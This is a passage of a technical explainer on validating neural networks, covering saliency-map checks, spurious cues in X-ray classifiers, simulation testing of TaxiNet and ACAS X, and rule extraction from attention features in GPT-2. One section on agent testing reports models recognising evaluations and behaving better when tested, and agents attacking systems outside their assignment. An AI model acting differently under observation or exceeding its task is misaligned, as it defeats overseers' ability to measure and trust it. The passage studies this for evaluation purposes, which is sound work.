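| COVID-19 image receives the other image's letters | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Other image receives the COVID-19 image's letters | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top of an image without COVID-19 | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

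The last two columns follow from the published log-odds and *p*-values. These edits show that the letters and shoulders could change the answer in the images tested, but do not measure how often such cues decided it.

DeGrave and colleagues trained another pair of networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like those with it, and the reverse. The networks changed the letters and borders of the images, but also the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease. The team concluded that such genuine evidence accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance.

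Testing at another hospital does not reveal every false cue, because some cues are present at both hospitals. The study found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both collections. If either cue is related to the diagnosis in both collections, a network can use it and still do well on the outside test.

One of the study's lead authors, Joseph Janizek, told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where he worked, that problems became clear only after looking at many images. The type of map also affects which problems are visible. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted medically relevant areas, though there were also signs of false cues. Finer gradient maps of the same network also picked out heart-monitor wires,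 tubes and written annotations. The paper describes these only as possible shortcuts, and confirming that the network relied on them would require editing the image.

### A stereotype in the training data

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but scored only 82% on a separate test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers suspected that it was relying on gender, and confirmed this by changing the training data instead of the input.

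In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added photographs of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total for each class the same, then retrained the network. The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The improvement is consistent with the explanation, although the new photographs may differ from the old ones in other ways.

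Two years later, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager judged in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) that bias in a dataset is difficult to address with explanation methods. The cases above show that it is sometimes possible, but they are published successes, and false cues that nobody found do not appear in the literature.

### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network learned, it should change when the learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

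The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when the later layers were made random. Much of the fine detail in these maps evidently comes from the image itself, as it does in an edge detector's output. This is a problem for Guided Grad-CAM, because Selvaraju and colleagues had found that people who saw its maps trusted the more accurate of two networks more.

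Integrated gradients had a partial version of the problem because each score includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, this factor is zero everywhere except on the digit. The map therefore shows the digit's outline even if the weights are random, and a reviewer could easily mistake this for evidence that the network recognises the digit's shape.

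The weight test assumes that a good map looks very different once the weights are random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. When only the later layers are random, the earlier ones still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, so even a correct map may somewhat resemble the original. They add that the comparison favours noisy maps, which never resemble each other much. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the original results depend on the tasks Adebayo and colleagues chose.

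These objections make failing the test weaker evidence against a map. Passing still doesn't show that a map is accurate, since a pattern of pure noise computed from the weights would also pass.

### Hidden cues that the reviewer does not know about

In the horse and X-ray cases, nobody knew the right answer in advance. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues instead planted false cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The cues included a text tag and a stripe, which were easy to see, and a slight background blur. The team trained networks that demonstrably relied on these cues, then tested whether attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation would reveal the cues to someone who did not know what to look for.

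The maps were ineffective, especially for the blur. This is partly because a map can highlight only what is in the image. If a reviewer examines X-rays without the tag, the maps cannot highlight it and may look much like those of a sound network. Blur also has no clear location, so a map might highlight the dog's outline or the background, and neither would look strange.

Some maps also highlighted a tag when the network did not rely on it, so a reviewer who trusted them would have rejected a sound network.

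A clean-looking map is weak evidence that a network uses no false cue, even though planted cues are artificial and Lapuschkin and colleagues did discover a cue they did not know about. That cue was visible, always near the same corner, and present in a fifth of the horse photographs. The padding in the aeroplane photographs was more like the blur, and they missed it when they inspected the maps by eye. The experiments by Colin and colleagues suggest that the reviewer's own confidence in the map adds little.

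### What no complete and linear map can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, ask whether better mathematics could remove these problems. They consider any method that is both complete, meaning the scores add up as described above, and linear, meaning the map for a sum of two networks is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, another popular method.

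One input is enough to see the difficulty. Compare these two functions at *x* = 1, with a baseline of 0:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Both *f* and *g* go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness each gets a score of 1. But *g* climbs to 1.5 halfway and is falling when it reaches *x* = 1. If *x* increases to 1.1, *f* rises to 1.1 and *g* drops to 0.9, so a reviewer cannot tell from the score whether increasing *x* will raise or lower the output.

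The theorems extend this to networks with many inputs and to questions such as whether a network relies on a false cue. In the worst case, using the scores is no better than guessing. A rule that flags 80% of the networks with some property may also flag 80% of those without it.

The result assumes that the reviewer has no other information about the network and that the network could be any member of a rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet. The result does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient would distinguish *f* from *g*, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. It failed on Sundararajan's example because that involved changing the input from 2 to 0.

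Trained networks may be more regular than the worst case, as was also true for the proof about feature pictures in the previous section, and LRP did lead researchers to the source tag. But the theorems show that satisfying these two axioms does not by itself make a map reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network repeatedly on changed inputs. For example, one run at *x* = 1.1 is enough to tell *f* from *g*.

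### Testing a suspicion from a map

Changing inputs works well with one variable, but a photograph has too many possible edits to try them all. A map helps the reviewer choose where to start. If it highlights a corner of an X-ray, the reviewer can hypothesise, for example, that the network uses the letters there, and edit the image to test this.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may fall after an edit simply because the network has never seen an image with a piece missing. The random patches in the X-ray study address this objection because they disturb the image in a similar way without changing the suspected cue. Adding the cue where it does not belong, as with the tag on the sports car, is a different check. A reviewer should repeat both kinds of edit on many images and report how often the answer changes across all of them.

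If the edits have no effect, the highlighted region may not matter, or other parts of the input may be enough to produce the same answer. The Fisher vector model could recognise many horses from hurdles alone, so removing the tag from one of those photographs might not have changed the output. Editing several suspected cues together can help distinguish these two explanations.

Some cues are spread across an image, so a reviewer can't test them by editing one small region. A patient's sex, for example, affects much of a chest X-ray. The reviewer can instead compare the network's errors for men and women with the same diagnosis, which requires good patient records but no heat map.

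## Running the network in a simulated environment

Editing a photograph and running the network again shows how its output changes in response to one changed input. If the network steers a vehicle, each output also affects every later input, so a reviewer needs to run the network over many steps and observe what happens. A closed-loop simulation makes this possible without risking a real aircraft or car.

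### One cycle of the simulation

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. A simulation of it repeats four steps:

1. **State:** the simulator stores the aircraft's position, heading and speed, together with the weather and the time of day.
2. **Sensor reading:** it draws what a camera on the right wing would see.
3. **Action:** the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a short hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.
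4. **Next state:** a model of the aircraft's motion calculates where it will be a moment later, and the cycle starts again.

*SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for testing networks statistically, gives one version of the controller:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

Suppose that a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and that a controller uses both to set the steering angle. If the heading estimate is always one degree too high, the error seems minor in a single image. But an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and points one degree off course for 30 seconds ends up 2.6 metres to the side. This controller also responds to the distance, so the drift stops about 0.6 metres from the centreline, where the two steering corrections cancel. With an error of three degrees, the aircraft settles 1.8 metres away. *Formal Analysis and Redesign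 of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Errors that change direction at the wrong moments can do more harm than a constant error, because each correction makes the aircraft swing wider. The average error over separate images does not measure this effect. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), a study of self-driving model cars, cites earlier work which found that mean squared error on single images is a poor guide to how a network drives.

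### From a desktop computer to a real aircraft

NASA's F-15 team used four test beds, from a workstation to the aircraft itself. Jacklin and colleagues split testing into finer stages for controllers that learn in flight. Engineers begin on a desktop computer with simplified linear equations, which run quickly and are good enough for comparing designs. A workstation simulation then adds nonlinear behaviour, sensor errors and the dynamics of the actuators that move the control surfaces. Only the most promising designs justify the effort of building these detailed models.

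Later stages replace parts of the simulation with hardware. Using the real flight computer is especially valuable because computers handle exceptions differently and may differ in their numerical routines. Engineers can also connect the simulation to an actual aircraft on the ground, or to an "iron bird", a test rig with real actuators and flight wiring. Pilots take part in simulators with a cockpit, the most elaborate of which move to reproduce some of the sensations of flight.

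A test can also put a real vehicle in a partly simulated world. Boeing (2025) describes taxi tests with a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. The real airfield was too quiet, so the team digitally recreated normal airport activity. Engineers in a trailer transcribed air traffic control instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where the crew accepted and confirmed them. The team also used FutureFlight Central, which NASA describes as an air traffic control simulation facility. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated a machine-learning taxi system in a joint project with EASA on what regulators should require.

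### Choosing which situations to run

The most orderly choice is a fixed grid, in which the tester picks several values for each variable and runs every combination. This works for two or three variables, but ten variables at ten values each would require 10 billion runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, one computer working in real time would need about 9,500 years. A grid can also miss faults that occur only between its values.

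Random sampling copes better with many variables, because the number of runs needed for a given statistical bound does not depend on how many there are. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all situations leads to failure. The chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

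$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. To lower that bound to one in a million, the tester needs 3 million runs without a failure. If a run fails and the developers change the network, the count restarts from zero.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If a network fails whenever there is snow on the runway, and the sampler produces snow once in 10,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 runs will include no snow. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.1% for the sampled distribution, but at an airport with snow on one day in twenty, the network would fail on 5% of days.

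Other formulas apply when some runs fail. *SAVER* started TaxiNet 5 metres from the centreline at an angle of 10 degrees, added noise to the camera images, and measured how far from the line the aircraft was after 100 metres. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the number of runs needed to estimate the whole distribution of distances to within *ε*, with a probability of at most *β* of being wrong:

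$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With *ε* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, 381 runs are needed. These were enough to show that the aircraft could not get within 1 metre of the line at least 90% of the time. They would not be enough for a rare failure, since reducing *ε* to 0.001 raises the number to 3.8 million.

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. It needs a score for how close a run came to breaking the requirement, because a plain pass or fail gives it no direction to follow. If the aircraft must always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, a suitable score is

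$$\rho = 1.5 - \max_t |p_t|$$

where $p_t$ is the distance from the line at time *t*. A run that strays 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that strays 2 metres scores −0.5. The search keeps changing the conditions in whatever way lowers the score. Jacklin and colleagues describe a NASA-era tool, RASCLE, that works out in which direction a controller's stability falls fastest and follows it, so as to find unstable regions in as few runs as possible.

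A search may find failures that random sampling would take years to reach. It does not give a failure rate, because it deliberately looks for the worst cases. If it finds no failures, there may still be some in cases it did not test.

### Searching for near-collisions

Collision-avoidance systems warn pilots about nearby aircraft and tell them to climb, descend or hold their vertical rate. From the mid-2010s, a team from NASA and several American research laboratories tested prototypes of ACAS X, which was being developed to replace the existing system, TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the work. The prototypes were compiled programs that the team could run but not look inside, rather than neural networks like those in the ACAS Xu proofs. The method needs only a system's outputs, so it works on neural networks too.

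The simulator contained two or three aircraft, each with ACAS X, sensors, a pilot and a model of its motion. The pilots obeyed every instruction, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. Otherwise, they flew according to a statistical model learned from American radar data. A near mid-air collision was any case in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

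A determined search can nearly always make simulated aircraft collide, for instance by having a pilot swerve at the last second. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely route to a near-collision:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a near-collision}$$

Here $x_t$ is what the pilots do at step *t*, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is how likely that is in situation $s_t$. A near-collision that needs two manoeuvres, each with a likelihood of 1 in 100, is a worse answer than one that needs a single such manoeuvre.

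The search learns from rewards. At each step it receives the logarithm of that step's likelihood, so adding rewards is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. At the end it receives a bonus if there was a near-collision. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so that it treats a miss by 600 feet as more promising than a miss by 5,000 feet.

Since the team could not set the program's internal state, the search chose the random seed for each step instead. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, which makes every failure repeatable. The search arranges the seeds in a tree and, at each branch *s*, picks the seed *x* with the highest value of

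$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

*Q* is the average reward so far from that choice, and *N* counts visits to the branch and to the seed. The second term is large for seeds the search has rarely tried, and the constant *c* sets how much it explores.

The search found 18 near-collisions from 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and 25 from 100 with three aircraft. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

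Many of the two-aircraft cases came from bad timing. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, pilots first manoeuvred against the instruction or suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these very unlikely in practice. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that would have made pilots more careful.

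The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs, with one aircraft climbing and the other descending. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they move around it. In the simulated failure, all three received conflicting messages, followed the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. Lee and colleagues report no other outside confirmation of any of the failures, and nobody recreated one in flight.

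The searches began in situations likely to go wrong and then made them worse, so the 18% is not an accident rate. Researchers used random sampling to estimate rates. In a study of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 0.0174% with ACAS X and 0.0218% with TCAS.

The team also ran both systems side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. Searching from 2,700 starting situations for each type of failure, they found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS. One of the TCAS cases shows why a test has to include the pilots' delay in responding. Two aircraft approached nearly head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS gave its instructions just as they crossed. Obeying brought them closer together. TCAS reversed the instructions, but by the time the pilots responded, the aircraft had crossed again. The new instructions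 led them into a third crossing and a near-collision. ACAS X avoided this by acting slightly earlier and keeping its first instructions.

These results became part of the evidence for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

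### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator with realistic graphics. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they did not know where to expect gaps. A program varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm. Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, it had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there.

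Random sampling was enough to find failures. In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. To find out why, the team plotted the score against each variable:

- **Early morning:** TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centreline, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to dim light.
- **A runway intersection:** aircraft that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway veered off it completely. Another runway crosses at 1,450 metres and interrupts the markings.
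- **Clear afternoons:** results were erratic at 2 to 3 pm without clouds, although TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest.

A grid could easily have missed the intersection, because ten evenly spaced starting points over 2,000 metres would include 1,333 and 1,556 metres but nothing in between.

The afternoon failures were the hardest to explain. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture soon after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, though clouds made it much fainter. When the researchers reran the same afternoons with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. This test is like cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph, but it is easier to do cleanly because the simulator changes nothing else.

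To find out which part of the system was at fault, the team also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading, which are always available in a simulator, instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft now met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network, not the controller.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on the same number of images, chosen in three different ways.

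| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on the time of day. The last version rarely left the runway at the intersection but still strayed several metres there. It did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. When the team instead continued training the first retrained version with added images of the intersection, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fixing one fault can evidently cause others, so a reviewer should repeat all the runs, not only the ones that failed.

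The retrained networks had an advantage in this test because the same program generated both their training images and the test runs. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate far too high for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for service.

They also tried a guided search on the first retrained version, and it found the weak spot without anyone looking at a map of the airport. After about 1,200 runs, it put 79% of its starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, close to the intersection, and most of the rest between 1,200 and 1,400.

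### Disturbing the camera images

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a much smaller taxiing network on the same kind of task. The network had 32 ReLU units and received a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. In 400 random runs between 9 am and 3 pm, the aircraft was never much more than 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. With no failures in 400 runs, the failure rate is below about 0.75% for those hours and the four kinds of cloud tested.

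Real taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and paint spots. Julian and colleagues represented such disturbances by letting each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to a limit *δ*. Searching over 128 separate pixels at every step would be impractical, so they used Marabou, the solver that Prophecy relies on, to find which disturbance within the limit would turn the rudder furthest to either side. The search then had to choose only the size and direction of the push at each step.

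With *δ* at 0.027, the search found no way to force the aircraft more than 10 metres from the line. With *δ* at 0.028, about 7 steps on a scale of 255, it succeeded after 26 seconds. At 0.04, pushing constantly to one side forced the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 seconds. At 0.035, a constant push failed, but the search succeeded by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the search could choose among six pushes of different strengths, it made the aircraft swing from side to side until it left the taxiway. Random disturbances of the same maximum size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the line.

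In the successful runs, the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. To check this, the team replayed the strategy from different starting points. Aircraft that crossed between dashes reached the edge of the taxiway, while those that crossed over a dash stayed on the taxiway. An engineer can use this finding, for example by training the network on more images taken between dashes.

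The disturbances were less realistic. The solver chooses the worst pattern of pixels each second, whereas nothing selects a real puddle's appearance to be the worst case. Julian and colleagues suggested that future work include skid marks and puddles, as well as a trial with a real aircraft to check whether X-Plane was accurate enough.

### How well simulated failures predict real ones

Neither of the two taxiing studies reproduced its failures on a real runway or compared X-Plane's images with photographs. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only above a setting of about 25%, so TaxiNet was never tested in drizzle. The shadow problem could well occur on a real runway, because a wing camera does capture the aircraft's shadow, but when it causes trouble depends on how X-Plane draws the shadow.

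Stocco and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality using a one-sixteenth-scale car. They copied its 11-metre indoor track into a simulator and matched the cameras, speed and steering. They then trained three types of driving network, once on simulated images and once on real ones. Each of the six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the road.

The real car had no instrument to record its position on the track, so the team used a network that makes simulated images look like photographs. Because the simulator gives the car's exact position in every image, the team could use the converted images to train a second network to estimate position from real photographs. On 6,638 photographs with known positions, the average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width.

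In normal driving, the steering angles in simulation and reality did not differ significantly, but the paths did. The real cars made sharper and more frequent corrections than the simulated ones. Someone who compared only the networks' outputs would have missed this difference.

The team then altered the images while the cars were driving, using blur, fog, changes in brightness and patterns calculated to mislead the network. The table adds up the published results for the three types of network, which drove one lap for each alteration in each setting.

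| Alteration | Laps in each setting | Failed in simulation | Failed in reality | Left the track for good, simulation | Left the track for good, reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Calculated patterns | 36 | 32 | 22 | 28 | 22 |

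Excluding the calculated patterns, the cars failed on a similar number of laps in simulation and in reality, 197 of 285 simulated laps and 206 real ones. However, the simulation underestimated the effect of blur and brightness, and the real cars were more often unable to get back on the track. It overestimated the effect of the calculated patterns, probably because real images vary more, which disrupts the pattern. A reviewer therefore cannot correct the simulated results by adding the same margin to each.

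Because each setting had its own trained networks, some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the images. The tests also used a small car on an indoor track, so the results may not apply to aircraft. Still, simulation helped the team decide which physical tests to run. They could halve the number of these tests by repeating only the simulated laps on which the network had been unusually uncertain, at the risk of missing some failures.

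Other researchers try to narrow the gap by using real images. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a simulator that transforms each frame of a recorded drive to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. If the car gets too far from the recorded path, the frames no longer contain enough information, and the simulator puts the car back in the middle of the road. The simulator can therefore show how the car starts to leave its lane, but not what happens afterwards. For landing aircraft, *LARD* (2023) provides a test in which a network trained to find runways in synthetic images has to find the same runways in real footage.

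Another approach is to prove that the aircraft stays on course for every image a camera might plausibly capture. No one can write down which arrays of pixels look like a runway, so *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a second network that generates runway images from a few numbers, and checks the taxi controller on every image this generator can produce. The guarantee does not cover shadows or skid marks that the generator cannot produce.

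### Simulated tasks for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Its simulation follows the same cycle as TaxiNet's. The state is a set of files, accounts and messages, the sensor reading is text, and each command changes what the agent reads next. The computers usually run ordinary software, so the tester need not approximate any physics, but the company, its staff and the reason for the task are fictional.

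The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models in simulated tasks of this kind. If a tester switches off a product's safeguards, the result applies only to the model without them, in the situations the tester chose. Testers cannot use it to predict how often the released product would misbehave.

A single run is not enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the same task can end differently each time. If a model attacks computers outside its assignment in 30% of runs, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. If it does so in only 6% of runs, the chance falls to 46%, so more than half of testers who stopped after ten runs would miss it.

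Results also go out of date quickly, because each generation of models can complete longer tasks than the last. Tasks that were difficult at the start of a year may be too easy to distinguish between models by the end of it.

The gap between simulation and reality takes a different form with agents, because a model may work out from the text that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that models sometimes did so, and that this could make them behave better. This undermines the statistical bound, because the calculation for 3,000 clean runs assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will work. If the model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the runs sample only situations that look like tests, and even 3 million of them would not bound the failure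 rate elsewhere. Making the invented company more convincing helps, but a tester can rarely be sure that the model has not recognised the test.

Unlike a simulated aircraft, which cannot damage a real one, an agent under test issues real commands, and only the isolation of the test computers keeps those commands away from other people's systems. If a configuration mistake leaves the computers connected to the internet, an agent that is supposed to break into an invented company could attack a real one. An assessor therefore has to check the test environment as carefully as the model before running such a test.

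## Rules and features inside language models

A language model that recognises a simulated task as a test may behave better in it than in real use. Its answers may not reveal this, but its activations might, so researchers have adapted rule extraction and feature visualisation to language models. So far, these methods can explain single features or single answers, but not a whole model.

The older methods don't carry over directly, partly because of the inputs. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts of 64 tokens. Tokens also have no natural order, so a rule can't specify a meaningful range of them the way a rule for a flight controller can require an altitude between 20,000 and 21,000 feet.

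Another obstacle is that a language model recalculates for each text how much every earlier token counts. The word that matters may be 3 tokens back or 300. In the four-input unit from earlier sections, by contrast, input *a* always arrives over the same link, with a weight of 2.1.

A single unit also rarely has one clear meaning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that units in language models typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions, probably in part because a model represents more concepts than it has units. A reviewer could therefore learn nothing from a rule that starts "if unit 312 is above 0.6", even if the rule is accurate.

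### How attention combines tokens

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small. Attention layers move information between tokens. The layers in between, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process each position separately. Every attention layer has several heads, and each head repeats the same steps for every token:

1. It scores the current token against itself and every earlier token.
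2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. It adds up information from all those tokens in proportion to their shares.

If $x_i$ is the list of numbers at position *i*, the output at position *t* is

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j)}$$

Training sets the three tables of weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The shares $a_{t,i}$ depend on the text. If two tokens score 2 and 0, their shares are 88% and 12%. Adding a third token can weaken the influence of the first two by reducing their shares. If the third token scores 3, it gets 71%, and the first token's share falls to 26%.

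### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a long list. (Colin and colleagues used one to find features in image models.) For a list of activations *x*, it computes

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + \text{error}$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature *j* and $f_j(x)$ is its activation, which is never negative and usually 0. Training reduces the error and penalises the network for using many features at once.

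A layer with two units can hold three features. Suppose that "Canadian city" has the direction (1, 0), "past tense" has (−0.5, 0.87) and "computer code" has (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes with all three, so its value alone doesn't identify any of them. To recover the features, an autoencoder multiplies the activations by each direction, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with 0. For a text about Montreal, with activations (1, 0), the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and only "Canadian city" remains.

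If the text is also in the past tense, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features come out at about 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their activations cancel out and the autoencoder detects none of them. The method works well only when few features are active at once.

The autoencoder's features come without labels. To label one, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most and guesses what they have in common.

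### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replace this guesswork with rules about which tokens turn a feature on or off. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and looked for three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules** need one token somewhere before another. One feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
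- **Absence rules** describe a token that suppresses the feature. Another feature is active at the "com" of a web address, unless the text contains "twitter".
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something appears. A third feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

Attention can produce a counting rule, which resembles an M-of-N rule, through the shares it gives to tokens. Suppose the token at the start of the text scores 2 and adds nothing to the output, while each "games" scores 0 and adds its full share. The output is 0.12 with one "games", 0.21 with two and 0.29 with three, so with a threshold of 0.2 the feature switches on at the second mention.

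The search for skip-gram rules starts from the weights, which makes it a decompositional method. For an output feature *u*, it calculates two scores:

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

The value score measures how strongly an earlier feature *k* promotes the output feature. The attention score measures how strongly a feature *q* at the current token directs attention to *k*. With 24,576 input features there are about 600 million pairs, so the program narrows them down:

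1. It takes the 100 features with the highest value scores.
2. For each, it takes the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. It ranks the pairs by multiplying the two scores. Alternatively, it measures on a small set of examples how much the output feature would change if a pair's attention score changed slightly.

For the "If … then" feature, the scores are as follows.

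| Earlier token | Value score | Current token | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.018 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.012 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.008 |

The top pair explains the most active examples. The last pair is hard to interpret, and a reviewer who read every rule would have to decide whether "Both … én" was an oddity of the network or noise.

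### How well the rules fit

The rules predict that a feature is active if at least one of its pairs is present. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 randomly chosen features from each head. For each feature, they took the 100 texts that activated it most and 100 random texts in which it was inactive, and tested the rules on half of these texts. An appendix instead gives 150 of each and a three-way split.

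About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking pairs on examples rather than by weights alone found more of the active texts with fewer rules, but produced more false alarms. The fit was weaker in later layers, where features needed more rules.

Predicting when a feature is active is easier in this test than in ordinary text. The feature is active in half the examples, so a rule that always predicts "active" gets a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. The inactive examples are also random, and few resemble the active ones. A rule that catches every active case and raises a false alarm on 2% of inactive ones has a precision of 98% in a balanced test. But if the feature is active at only one token in 1,000, the same rule raises about 20 false alarms for every active token it catches, and its precision falls to 5%. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their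 test favours recall over precision.

The rules also leave out a lot of the network. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds to a token, so a rule is easy to read. In later layers, the inputs are features that need describing too, and the rules skip the MLP layers in between. Each rule uses only one feature at each of two tokens, although the attention between them depends on all their features together. The rules predict when an attention feature is active, but not how it affects the model's answer.

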